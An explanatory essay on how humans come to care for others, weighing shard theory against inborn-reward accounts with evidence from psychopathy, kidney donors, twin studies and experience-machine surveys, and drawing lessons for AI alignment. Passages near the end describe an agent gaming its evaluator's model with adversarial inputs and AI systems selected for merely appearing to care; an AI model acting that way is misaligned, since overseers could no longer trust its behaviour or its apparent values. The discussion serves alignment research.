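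An experiment on monkeys bears on whether such learning lasts. Basile and colleagues removed the anterior cingulate cortex and found that the monkeys could no longer learn which actions benefited others, but they kept performing the helpful actions they had learned before the operation (described in Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps, 2020, *Anterior cingulate cortex*). A shard theorist would expect a value to survive like this after the process that created it is gone. But unlearning is a form of learning, so the operation may also have stopped the monkeys from unlearning these actions. The result therefore does not contradict Byrnes's claim that a healthy brain discards desires that are no longer rewarded.

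People can also become more or less empathic by watching others. According to *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, people who observed highly empathic or unempathic people changed their own ratings of empathy in the same direction, and their brain responses to other people's pain also changed. The size of the change matched the prediction of a reward-learning model. So other people influence the strength of the inborn drive, which agrees with Pope's remark that people give one another feedback on what to value.

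### Paying people for a stranger's happiness

Yi Zhang and Leor Hackel, psychologists at the University of Southern California, come closest to testing the two-feature example directly in *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025). They ran four online experiments with a total of 1,500 American adults to test whether people can attach reward to another person's mental state itself, and not just to cues such as smiles.

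In the procedure Wachtel describes in *How the Brain Learns to Care*, participants watched a cartoon character in good and bad moments of everyday life, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, a number on the screen rose or fell to show whether the participant had gained or lost. Some participants gained when the character was happy, and others gained when it was unhappy.

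Later the participants saw new scenes with the same character and no rewards. Those who had been rewarded when the character was happy reported more empathy than those who had been rewarded when it was miserable. They also worked harder to earn rewards while looking at the character's happy moments. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, knowing which ones it would like. People who had learned to associate its happiness with gains were more likely to choose a card it liked, or hesitated longer before choosing another, even when choosing the one it liked meant fewer points for them.

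The participants' reactions to the new scenes matter most, because someone who had learned only that a picture of a dog meant money would have had no reason to react to a different piece of good luck. The participants evidently valued something the scenes had in common, most likely the character's happiness. This clearly supports the first half of the shard account, in which reward strengthens a concept the learner already has and the value then carries over to new situations. Money has no natural connection with a cartoon character's feelings, so the experimenters created the link themselves.

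However, the other group had learned that the character's happiness cost them money, and resentment in that group could account for part of the gap. On Byrnes's theory, the compassion circuit has an inborn setting that marks other people as friends or enemies. A few profitable scenes might have marked the character as a friend, and the participants' ordinary Sympathy Reward might then have produced the rest of the gap. Every participant was an adult with working social instincts, which no version of this experiment on adults could remove.

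The accounts predict different things about how long the care lasts. If association alone created it, it should fade as participants keep seeing the character happy without being paid, until they are as indifferent as they were at the start. If the payments only switched on an existing drive, each happy scene would produce a small reward of its own, and the care could last for years after the money stopped. Wachtel reports that the attachment stayed strong once the rewards ended, which slightly favours Byrnes's account. But a friendship has to last through far more unrewarded good news than an online experiment can present.

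## Callous people and extreme altruists

Some people seem to lack some of the inborn social traits that Zhang and Hackel's volunteers had, and a few seem to have them to an unusual degree. If care for others comes mainly from general learning, anyone with ordinary intelligence and an ordinary upbringing should acquire it. But if it depends on particular inborn rewards, people who differ in those rewards should differ in how much they care, even when they grow up in the same home.

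### Knowing without caring

Psychopathy is a personality type that combines callousness and shallow emotion with manipulation and impulsive rule-breaking. Many psychopaths understand other people well enough to deceive them, so their world models evidently include other people's feelings. In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser tested whether psychopaths also understand right and wrong. The researchers gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people, and all three groups judged them in the same pattern. For instance, they all found it worse to save several lives by killing someone with one's own hands than by less direct means.

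In 1997, James Blair and colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 others, and measured how much the men sweated, which is a sign of arousal. The psychopathic men reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening ones. This suggests that their weaker response is specific to other people's suffering. It may be broader, though, since the review *Psychopathy to Altruism* describes muted responses to facial expressions of every kind. The review also describes a smaller amygdala, a brain structure that helps process emotion.

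Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched films of one hand caressing, hurting or rejecting another. The offenders showed less activity than the other men in brain regions that respond when a person has the same experience himself. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, which suggests that the offenders could empathise when asked but did not do so unprompted.

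Under the learning rule from the smiling-friend example, if a friend's joy brings a child a reward of 0.1 instead of 1, the child's attachment to that joy can never exceed 0.1, however many friends the child has. The child would still learn to predict what other people feel, because prediction does not require caring about those feelings.

A general weakness in learning from bad outcomes might instead explain part of psychopathic offenders' callousness, because they also tend to learn poorly from punishment in tasks that involve no other people. The samples are also small and consist of men the police caught, many of whom had a history of drug use or a violent childhood.

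### Twins and orphanages

Twin studies can partly separate upbringing from inheritance. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people, while both kinds usually share a home. If *r*<sub>MZ</sub> and *r*<sub>DZ</sub> are the correlations of a trait within identical and fraternal pairs, a simple estimate of heritability, the share of the variation between people that goes with genetic differences, is

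*h*² = 2(*r*<sub>MZ</sub> − *r*<sub>DZ</sub>).

Correlations of 0.7 and 0.4, for example, would give a heritability of 0.6.

Essi Viding, Blair and colleagues (2005) applied a version of this method to 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins in England and Wales. Teachers rated the children for callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and empathy, which often precede adult psychopathy. Genes accounted for about 67% of the gap between the most callous children and the average child, and the shared home had no detectable effect. Genes accounted for 81% of the equivalent gap in antisocial behaviour when the antisocial children were also callous, but 30% when they were not.

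These effects are large, but they do not identify the mechanism. A gene might weaken a reward circuit, or it might change where a child looks. Mark Dadds and colleagues reported in 2006 that boys with such traits had trouble recognising fear in faces, except when told to look at the eyes. A boy who rarely looks at eyes will miss many of the smiles and frowns that other children learn from. Heritability also concerns only the differences between people, so an inborn drive that everyone had in equal strength would add nothing to it, even if all human care depended on that drive.

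In Romania's orphanages, each carer looked after many children, and often no one came when a baby cried. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project randomly assigned 136 children, most of them under two and a half, to foster families or continued care in institutions. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues (2015) assessed them again at about age twelve. Children who had begun life in an institution had more callous-unemotional traits than children who had never lived in one. Boys placed in foster families were less callous than boys who had stayed in institutions, and the difference seemed to depend on how well their carers responded to distress, not on how warm the carers were. The researchers found no such benefit for girls.

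Random assignment makes this much better evidence about causes than a comparison of good and bad homes. But an effect that appears in only one sex, in a sample of this size, could be due to chance. The orphanages also deprived children of stimulation, conversation and sometimes food, so nobody can say which loss caused the harm. Children from such places are more often indiscriminately friendly than callous, and may wander off with a stranger.

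The two findings are compatible. Nearly all of Viding's twins grew up in homes that provided enough affection, and a factor that hardly varies cannot explain much variation. Inborn differences seem to matter far more than upbringing among children raised in such homes, but upbringing can matter too when children get much less affection. It is hard to explain callous children from ordinary homes if ordinary social experience and a general learning method are enough to produce care, or to explain the orphans if the inborn drive alone produces it.

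### A kidney for a stranger

Extreme altruists, by contrast, include people who give a kidney to a stranger. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* reports about 4,000 such donors in the United States between 2001 and 2022. They undergo major surgery and can expect nothing in return. Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, has spent years comparing them with other people. One of her main tools measures how quickly generosity falls as social distance increases.

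Participants imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them. Number 1 is their closest friend or relative, and number 100 may be someone they recognise but could not name. For several places on the list, they choose repeatedly between keeping some money and giving it up for that person. The point at which they switch shows how much they would sacrifice. Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin found in *Social Discounting* (2006) that the amount people will forgo to give someone else $75 follows a hyperbola:

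*v* = *V* / (1 + *kN*)

Here *N* is the recipient's place on the list, *v* is the amount the participant will give up, and *V* is what that amount would be at a distance of zero. The discount rate, *k*, determines how steeply generosity falls with distance.

Suppose two people both have a *V* of $80, but one has a *k* of 0.05 and the other has a *k* of 0.01. The first will give up 80 / (1 + 0.05 × 20), or $40, for the 20th person on the list. The second will give up 80 / (1 + 0.01 × 20), or about $67.

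| Recipient's place on the list (*N*) | Given up if *k* = 0.05 | Given up if *k* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $76 | $79 |
| 5 | $64 | $76 |
| 20 | $40 | $67 |
| 50 | $23 | $53 |
| 100 | $13 | $40 |

The two are almost equally generous to a best friend, but the second person treats the 100th acquaintance as the first treats the 20th. Kruti Vekaria, Marsh and colleagues found this difference between 21 kidney donors and 39 controls, according to Georgetown University (2017). If *V* is the same in both groups, the donors' *k* must be a fifth of the controls', because *kN* must be the same for the donors' 100th acquaintance and the controls' 20th.

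The researchers also tested whether donors feel closer to strangers than other people do, by having participants place figures on a screen to show how far away various relatives, friends and neighbours seemed. Donors and controls placed them at almost the same distances, as Kalenscher (2017) explains in a commentary on the study. So donors seem to picture their social world as everyone else does, but to value the most distant people in it more. Psychopathy looks like the reverse case, in which a person models others adequately but values them too little.

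Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023) broadly confirmed the result in a larger study, *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*. They compared 207 controls with 347 altruists, including 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, 27 who had won medals for heroic rescues and 53 aid workers. Of these participants, 275 did the discounting task. The natural logarithm of *k* was 1.33 lower in the kidney donors than in the controls (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 2.24), which means their *k* was about a quarter of the controls', with a plausible range from a tenth to two-thirds. Rescuers and bone marrow donors also had a lower *k* on average, but those differences could be due to chance. A statistical model that used *k* and four personality scores distinguished altruists from controls moderately well, and would rank a random altruist above a random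 control about 76% of the time.

The extra generosity does not seem to harm the donors' closest relationships, according to *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*.

### Empathy or value?

Marsh and her colleagues had earlier scanned the brains of 19 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger and 20 controls. The donors had a larger right amygdala, which responded more strongly to fearful faces, and they were better at recognising fear, according to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic*. In *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists*, the researchers called these features the inverse of those seen in psychopaths and suggested that both groups lie on a "caring continuum".

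Brain scans of adults cannot show whether a large amygdala makes people generous or a generous life enlarges the amygdala. Better evidence comes from patients with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that can destroy part of the amygdala. In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, these patients gave less than controls overall, and their giving fell faster with social distance. Differences in empathy, personality or number of friends did not explain the result. The amygdala therefore seems to help determine *k*, but it is unclear whether it does so through an inborn reward or through associations stored over a lifetime.

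The evidence that donors are unusually empathic is mixed. *Is costly punishment altruistic?* found no difference between donors and controls in self-reported empathy. Rhoads's group likewise found that empathy scores did not distinguish altruists, and that donors reported less personal distress in emergencies than controls did. These results are hard to reconcile with any theory in which people help mainly to stop a painful feeling of their own, which they could also do by looking away.

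Brain scans suggest more empathy in the donors than the questionnaires do. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which 25 donors and 27 controls felt pain and watched a stranger in pain. The two experiences produced more similar brain activity in the donors than in the controls. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* adds that this difference disappeared for pain when the researchers asked everyone to empathise, but remained for fear of upcoming pain. In both this experiment and Meffert's experiment with offenders, people differed most in how they responded without prompting, as one would expect if they differed less in their ability to empathise than in how rewarding they found other people's welfare.

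These comparisons share weaknesses. The money in Vekaria's task was imaginary, and Kalenscher points out that the donors presumably knew that the researchers were studying them for their altruism, so they may have answered as they thought an altruist should. Rhoads and colleagues reply that altruists do not match the popular stereotype. When they asked two samples of about 200 Americans each to predict the altruists' personalities, both samples got only one of six traits right. This is a good defence of the personality scores but not of the discounting result, because the same Americans correctly predicted that altruists would give more to distant people.

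Everyone in these studies had also donated before the tests began. Giving away a kidney, and hearing about it from friends for years, might itself make a person more generous. To rule this out, researchers would have to test hundreds of thousands of people and wait a decade for a few of them to donate. A more practical approach is to look for early signs of altruism in babies. *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy* found that babies' responses to fearful faces at seven months predicted how much they helped at fourteen months. A long history of social learning is unlikely by seven months, but some learning is still possible.

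Ideas may matter as well. Some donors give religious reasons, and others cite a utilitarian duty to do the most good. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 donors with 58 matched controls and found that the donors cared more about harm, but not about fairness, loyalty or any other moral concern on the questionnaire. The donors also agreed more strongly that people should help others impartially. A person could have inherited that concern or learned it in church. One attempt to teach it failed. *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists’ generosity for socially distant others* (Rhoads, O’Connell and colleagues, 2023) found that training in loving-kindness meditation, in which people practise wishing others well, made the choices feel harder but did not make anyone more generous. This is only weak evidence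 against learning, because a meditation course is short compared with a childhood.

The simplest version of the shard account does not easily explain the donors, because the 100th person on a donor's list has supplied very few rewards. Either the donor has learned to value something more general, such as anyone in need, or the donor finds the thought of anyone's welfare itself more rewarding. Both explanations predict a low *k*.

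### What the genome can reach

If inborn rewards matter this much, AI designers need to know what those rewards are. Turner argues that they must be fairly simple, because the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will store a learned concept such as family or death. It also seems hopeless for an inborn circuit to find the concept by searching the brain. The circuit can reward only what it can detect, such as sweetness, warmth or the shape of a smile. Yet people value their families, so Turner concludes that crude rewards and a good learning process must be enough to produce such values.

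Pope expects the genome to indirectly influence what people learn. His example is imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to a cluster of visual features it sees early in life. These features usually belong to its mother, but the circuit is so imprecise that they can also belong to a human.

Byrnes agrees that genes cannot pick out those neurons, but he disputes the word "crude". He guesses that describing the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes. The circuits would then be far simpler than the values they produce, but still intricate. His sympathy circuit, which responds to the thought of a friend, is one example of how an inborn circuit could work even though genes cannot pick out those neurons. Asterisk reports that he expects the brain to contain hundreds or thousands of learned predictors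 that connect concepts to inborn responses in this way. The magazine also cites a 2023 study of mice by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes places the inborn circuits in these regions, and evolution would have had little reason to put so much variety there if the circuits were simple.

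Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, accuses shard theory of treating the mind as nearly a blank slate. He points out that heritability appears throughout the brain, including the cortex, where shard theorists assume learning starts from more or less random connections. The heritability of behavioural traits also tends to rise with age. If experience gradually built people's values, one might expect twins to grow less alike as their experiences accumulated.

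Byrnes accepts the twin studies but thinks a learning brain would produce the same pattern. Suppose a girl has inborn rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but she grows up without hearing any. She will not be an authoritarian child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more books, so she is more likely to come across ideas that suit her. Twins with the same inborn rewards would gradually come to live similar lives. As for the cortex, genes can set the large-scale wiring and leave the fine connections to learning, much as engineers fix the layout of an artificial neural network before training it.

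The evidence from callous people supports Byrnes and Miller on how much the inborn part matters, but it does not show how complicated that part is. Even if the circuit were as simple as Turner supposes, a single setting, such as the strength of the reward from a smile, could determine whether a child is kind or callous.

Developers can choose an AI's rewards and at least partly inspect the system, which gives them an advantage over parents, who cannot directly control a child's reward signals or read the child's thoughts to see what a reward is strengthening. Byrnes concedes that a developer with perfect insight, who rewarded an AI whenever its innermost plans were good, would probably end up with a good AI. Nobody has that insight yet, and a developer without it would have to know which rewards to write.

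### Kindness as an accident

Soares doubts that the process that makes humans care about others would work in a machine, even if someone wrote it down. He and Yudkowsky give their reasons in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They guess that our ancestors needed to predict friends and rivals, and that the easiest way was for each brain to use itself as a model of the others. People who imagined a neighbour's crushed toe then felt some of the pain themselves, and much of human sympathy may have grown from this. An AI starts with no pain of its own and no humanlike brain to use as a model, so it has to learn about people as it would learn about anything else. Even intelligent aliens might have evolved exact instincts about kinship instead, and felt nothing for anyone but relatives.

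The second accident they describe is cultural. In their reading of history, the mostly successful campaign to end slavery owed much to the Christian belief that all people are equal before God, which spread partly through missionaries. Most early societies had no similar belief. They think a different species would have reacted differently to each event along the way and reached a different outcome.

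Psychopaths are good evidence for part of this argument, since they show that even humans can model other people competently without caring about them. The leak story is more doubtful. Byrnes compared tofu with feta to argue that a learning brain would soon plug such a leak unless something kept rewarding it. Turner prefers to call kindness contingent rather than unnatural. If it grows predictably from certain rewards and experiences, engineers can hope to supply them, even if they first arose by accident.

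Soares also expects a trained goal to break into correlates, as he argued about the diamond robot, and he thinks human care is fragmented in the same way. Most people could not bring themselves to murder a hundred thousand others one by one, yet some could order a nuclear strike. A person who notices this might decide to care about distant victims as much as near ones, or to care no more about near ones than about a number in a report. The original training doesn't determine which. On the discount curve, someone with a *k* of 0.05 who wants to be consistent could lower *k* to zero and treat everyone as a close friend, or lower *V* and treat close friends as strangers. Turner replies, as he did about the diamond shard, that a strong concern for friends would weigh against the second option.

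### Equal power and rough fixes

One objection is that people behave well out of self-interest, and only because they hold roughly equal power. Someone who might fall ill or lose a fight has reason to support rules that protect the weak, and those rules may then come to cover people who were never strong. A person who had been all-powerful since birth, and could settle every dispute by destroying the opponent, would have learned none of this. A superintelligent machine would be in the same position.

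Shard theorists reply that parents have enormous power over small children and usually love them. This is a fair counterexample to the claim that care requires equality, but natural selection had a special reason to make parents care, so it may show only that a dedicated drive can produce care without equality. People who donate a kidney to a stranger are a better counterexample, because the recipient has no power over the donor and selection has no obvious reason to favour the gift. Still, every donor grew up among equals and learned manners from them. Donors therefore show that care can extend to people who cannot repay it, but not whether it would form in someone who had never needed anybody.

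An engineer may object to the comparison because alignment researchers want a method that works every time, whereas human care is a rough fix that works often enough for a species to survive. Soares and Yudkowsky call the variability of human values "antithetical to engineering". The process that produces human values is poor by this standard, since it results in both psychopaths and kidney donors.

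Pope draws the opposite conclusion from the same variability. Choosing the best of *n* people takes log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) bits of selection, so one bit picks the better of two. The most caring person in a thousand is therefore only about ten bits from the middle of the range. If the processes behind human care had reached their limit, people would differ very little in how much they care. They differ a great deal, so there must be factors that could be found and strengthened. Training shapes a network far more powerfully than picking the best of a thousand would.

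The American kidney donors allow a rough check. Four thousand people out of some 260 million adults is one in 65,000, or sixteen bits of selection, and their *k* was about a fifth of the usual value. Many generous people never think of donating, so the donors were not the 4,000 most caring Americans, and sixteen bits of selection for care itself might have a larger effect. But Pope's argument assumes that the person choosing can recognise care. Most of the public misjudged the personalities of real altruists, and a charming psychopath can look kinder than a shy donor. If developers select AI systems for appearing to care, each additional bit of selection also favours systems that are good at appearing to care, whether or not they do.

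The history of flight gives Pope's comparison with birds only mixed support. Wilbur Wright watched birds and concluded that they roll to one side by changing the angle of their wingtips. He later found a way to copy this while twisting a long cardboard box, and the brothers built an aircraft that could bank into its turns. Many rivals were still trying to steer with a rudder, as on a boat. But some forty years after the first flight, Orville said that the brothers had learned nothing useful from birds.

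## Care for what one will never observe

The volunteers in Zhang and Hackel's experiments could watch the character they had learned to care about. But much of what people care about happens out of sight, and they never learn how some of it turns out. A sceptic could argue that people who care in this way only want the pleasant belief that others are well. If so, human care would be poor evidence that reward can produce goals about the world.

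### What a choice is about

In a simple test of care, a dog owner chooses between two buttons. One makes the dog contented but leaves the owner grieving over it, and the other makes the dog miserable but leaves the owner happy about it.

The objection that she has only her present estimates to go on is true whichever button she presses. Suppose she scores outcomes from 0 to 10:

| What she predicts | Kind button | Soothing button |
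|---|---|---|
| The dog's happiness | 10 | 0 |
| Her own later belief about the dog's happiness | 0 | 10 |

An owner who chooses by the first row presses the kind button, and one who chooses by the second presses the soothing button. The choices differ because the first row is about a dog and the second is about the owner herself. The objection cannot explain this difference, since both rows are present estimates.

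We can find out which row she uses by asking what would change her mind. If a technician warns her that the kind button is broken and will do nothing for the dog, an owner who uses the first row no longer has a reason to press it. If he warns her instead that the soothing button's effect on her beliefs wears off after a week, that same owner has no reason to care. An owner who uses the second row would care about the second warning but not the first.

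The sceptic could still say that she wants the satisfaction of having decided kindly, which she feels as she presses the button. A commenter on the example pointed out that people who adopt a life goal need not expect it to make them happier later, and that they feel satisfied with the decision when they commit to it. A third button could give her the full satisfaction of having saved the dog, wipe her memory of the choice, and leave the dog as it was. If she wanted only the satisfaction, this button would be better than the kind one because it would spare her the grief, but most owners would presumably refuse it.

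### The experience machine

Psychologists and philosophers have put a similar choice to real people. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give its users any experience, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. He asked, "Should you plug into this machine for life, preprogramming your life's experiences?" (quoted in Rowland, 2017, *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*). Nozick expected most people to refuse. Many philosophers took the refusal as a decisive objection to hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it.

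Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the machine mainly because they are reluctant to leave the life they have, so in 2010 he reversed the choice. His participants imagined being told that they had spent their lives in such a machine by mistake. According to the McConnell Center's *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022), they could "remain connected to this machine", with no memory of the conversation, or "go back to your real life". He told one group of 24 students that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and another that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

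Most students would not leave the machine for prison, and only half would leave it for Monaco. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. He defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) and adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

Dan Weijers objected that De Brigard had only reversed the bias, since the machine was now the status quo. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he tried to remove it. His participants advised a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. The participants had to say what was best for Boris and ignore the effects on his family and friends.

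Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. The table shows how many people in each experiment preferred reality. It includes a 2018 survey by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, who used a shorter version of Nozick's story, and two later surveys from Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018).

| Experiment | Choice | Preferred reality |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine | 84% |
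| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine, shorter wording | 71% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Advise Boris, whose machine life is far more enjoyable | 45% |
| Rowland | Advise Boris, who is equally happy either way | 90% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Enter the machine and leave friends and family behind | 58% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Enter the machine after friends and family have entered their own | 32% |

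Among Weijers's students, 16% accepted Nozick's machine and about 55% recommended Boris's, a difference of some 40 percentage points. Weijers used intermediate versions of the story to estimate how much each change contributed. About 16 points came from removing distractions, such as the worry that the machine might break down. A third of those who refused Nozick's machine had rejected some part of the story in this way, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Another 12 points came from choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and the last 12 came from dividing the stranger's past life equally between the machine and reality.

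Only the last step deals purely with the status quo, and it also made a difference of about 12 points in an earlier run with 217 students. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce a person's attachment to her own present life, so the status quo accounts for between 30% and 60% of the difference. This seriously weakens the argument from Nozick's original story. But 45% still recommended reality to Boris when it would be much less pleasant, so the result does not show that people are indifferent to reality.

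De Brigard's own results also suggest that people weigh pleasure against reality. His prison and Monaco groups had the same status quo but differed by 37 points. Rowland concludes that many people value both pleasure and contact with reality, and will give up contact with reality for enough pleasure. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose the real one. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or assumed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

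The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this result because Rowland did not let people answer that the lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, since indifferent people should have ticked the two boxes about equally often, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference which life Boris chose. But even a slight preference can break a tie, so Rowland's experiment shows that reality matters to most people, but not how much.

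### Whom the refusers would miss

These experiments were designed to test hedonism, a theory about what is good for the person choosing, but some answers that spoil them for that purpose are useful evidence of what people care about. In *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*, Guido Löhr put several versions of the story to professional philosophers. One refused the machine, saying "I cannot ignore my husband and son", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This answer breaks the rules of the thought experiment, because participants are supposed to consider only their own good. But the machine could have supplied a perfect imitation of the husband and son, and the philosopher evidently did not want an imitation.

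Basil Smith argued in 2011 that relationships might also explain De Brigard's results, since a person who leaves the machine has to leave everyone he has ever known, or seemed to know. Weijers tested the importance of relationships in the two 2018 surveys. In the first, 42% of 140 Americans said they would enter a machine that offered better versions of their favourite people. In the second, he told 101 others that their friends, family and dependants had already entered their own machines and would be out of reach for ever, and 68% said they would enter.

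The machine offered the same experiences both times, so the change must have come from what people would lose or keep in reality. One explanation is that much of the reason people choose the real world is their attachment to particular people in it. But a hedonist can explain the change too, because real life without friends or family is lonely and therefore less pleasant. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to offer participants a real life with new friends who made them just as happy as the old ones.

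When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that made people feel good while they went on living among real things and people, the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. Part of the increase may be because a pill is less outlandish than a tank with electrodes, but the result suggests that many people object less to artificial pleasure than to losing contact with the world. De Brigard points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. But the friends they make there are real people, so the example shows only that people can do without real surroundings.

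### A sum with a missing number

Refusing the machine may reveal concern for a husband or a son, but it reveals little about strangers. Wentworth's claim that a person can value the happiness of someone she has never thought about sounds like a boast until one works through the arithmetic. Suppose Ana cares equally about her father, her neighbour and a man called Tomás, who lives in a city she will never visit. She scores an outcome by adding up their happiness. On Saturday she can either visit her father or help her neighbour move house. She has no idea how happy Tomás is, so his happiness is the unknown number *t*:

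| Ana's choice | Father | Neighbour | Tomás | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit her father | 9 | 4 | *t* | 13 + *t* |
| Help her neighbour | 6 | 9 | *t* | 15 + *t* |

Helping the neighbour is better by 2, whatever *t* may be. More generally, if *h*<sub>i</sub> is the happiness of person *i* and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight Ana gives it, the difference between two options is

Δ*u* = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> Δ*h*<sub>i</sub>.

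Δ*h*<sub>i</sub> is zero for anyone Ana's choice does not affect, so that person's term drops out. Ana can therefore care about eight billion people and still decide by thinking only about the two her choice affects.

The shortcut depends on simple addition. If Ana cared only about whoever was worst off, she would score the first option as the lowest of 9, 4 and *t*, and the second as the lowest of 6, 9 and *t*. If *t* were 10, helping her neighbour would score 6 and the other option 4. If *t* were 1, both would score 1 and she would have no reason to prefer either. So she would need to know how Tomás was doing before she could decide how to spend her Saturday. Anyone who cares about inequality is partly in this position, because how much it matters to help one person depends on how well off the others are.

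The same arithmetic explains why behaviour cannot reveal such values. Bea also cares about Ana's father and neighbour but gives Tomás a weight of zero. Her totals are 13 and 15, so she makes the same choice as Ana. As long as neither woman can affect Tomás, an observer could follow both for life without learning which one cares about him. *The Pointers Problem* makes this point about an ideally rational agent, so the point does not depend on human inconsistency or weakness of will. An AI system that tried to infer people's values only from their choices would learn nothing about these.

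But Ana and Bea do differ in what they would do. Suppose a letter asks for money for a clinic in Tomás's city, and a gift would raise his happiness by 5 and lower the giver's by 1. If both women also count their own happiness at full weight, Ana gives and Bea does not. Ana's care for Tomás was real before the letter came, in the sense that it already determined how she would respond. Sometimes no such request can come. Wentworth's example is someone who disappeared ten years ago. One can hope that this person is living happily, even with no way to help or find out. The only evidence for such care is what people say and feel. Saying that one cares about a missing stranger is easy and may win approval.

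Ana's brain also needs a way to learn to care about a man it has never encountered. Under the learning rule from the smiling-friend example, a feature's weight changes only when the feature is present, so no reward can teach Ana to care about Tomás in particular. Her concern for him must come from a more general feature, such as "a person is happy", whose weight could have been strengthened by rewards from her family and friends. The rule also partly protects care for absent people. While Ana never thinks about distant strangers, she has no unrewarded experiences that would weaken her concern for them. If she begins to think about them often, the concern will last only if the thought itself brings some reward, as Byrnes believes it does.

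### One girl or millions

Like Ana's letter, a charity's appeal gives people a way to affect someone they will never meet. In a 2007 study, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid participants five dollars to fill in a survey and then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Participants who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her photograph gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans gave an average of $1.14, and those who received both Rokia's story and the statistics gave $1.43.

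Someone who reasoned like Ana would have given the same amount in any group, since a few dollars buy about as much food whatever the donor has read. The third group's giving is the hardest to explain by that reasoning. They gave 40% less than people who had read only about Rokia, though the statistics gave them no reason to think their money would help her less.

In another experiment, the researchers first told some participants that people tend to give more to an identified victim. Gifts to Rokia fell from $2.83 to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed, going from $1.17 to $1.26. Participants became more consistent almost entirely by giving less to the girl. Soares worries about this kind of outcome when he says that reflection could lead people to care less about those near them instead of more about those far away.

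Later research makes the effect look much smaller. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 results and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered, which means that identification accounts for a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. The effect was clearest for a single poor child shown in a photograph, as in the original experiments.

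Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated two of the original experiments with about 1,000 people and reported in 2023 that they found no effect. They also reanalysed the pooled results and found signs that researchers had tended to publish successful experiments and not failures. However, their participants only imagined donating. People can be generous to everyone with imaginary money, which may hide a preference they would show with real money.

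So it is far from certain that people need to see a face before they care. Maier and colleagues think the main problem is that people respond very little to the number of victims, whether or not they see one of them. This also differs from Ana's arithmetic, in which helping a thousand people counts a thousand times as much as helping one. The original experiments contain some evidence of care without an image, because people who saw only statistics gave away more than a fifth of their pay. Some of them may have given to avoid looking mean, but that motive would have applied just as much to the people who read about Rokia.

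### Fooling one's own judgement

People can feel that strangers are well by reading fewer appeals, which is easier than sending money. More generally, anyone who chooses plans by how good they seem could look for plans that merely seem good. Even someone who is trying to find good plans tends to favour ones that seem better than they are. Suppose a woman compares ten equally good plans for seeing her friends, and her estimate of each contains a random, normally distributed error. On average, the plan that looks best will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. With a thousand plans, the average overestimate is about 3.2 standard deviations. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and it grows as a mind becomes able to consider more plans.

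*Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner and Baker, 2022) illustrates the danger with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares about working hard. The other cares only about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and he predicts her ratings with a mental model of her. At first they behave alike. Then the second child's model begins to reflect his mother's crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises her rating of any plan that involves being near the teacher. As this child becomes vastly more intelligent, he finds that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard while tilting his head at a particular angle makes the model return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The first child has no reason to look for such tricks, because they wouldn't involve any work.

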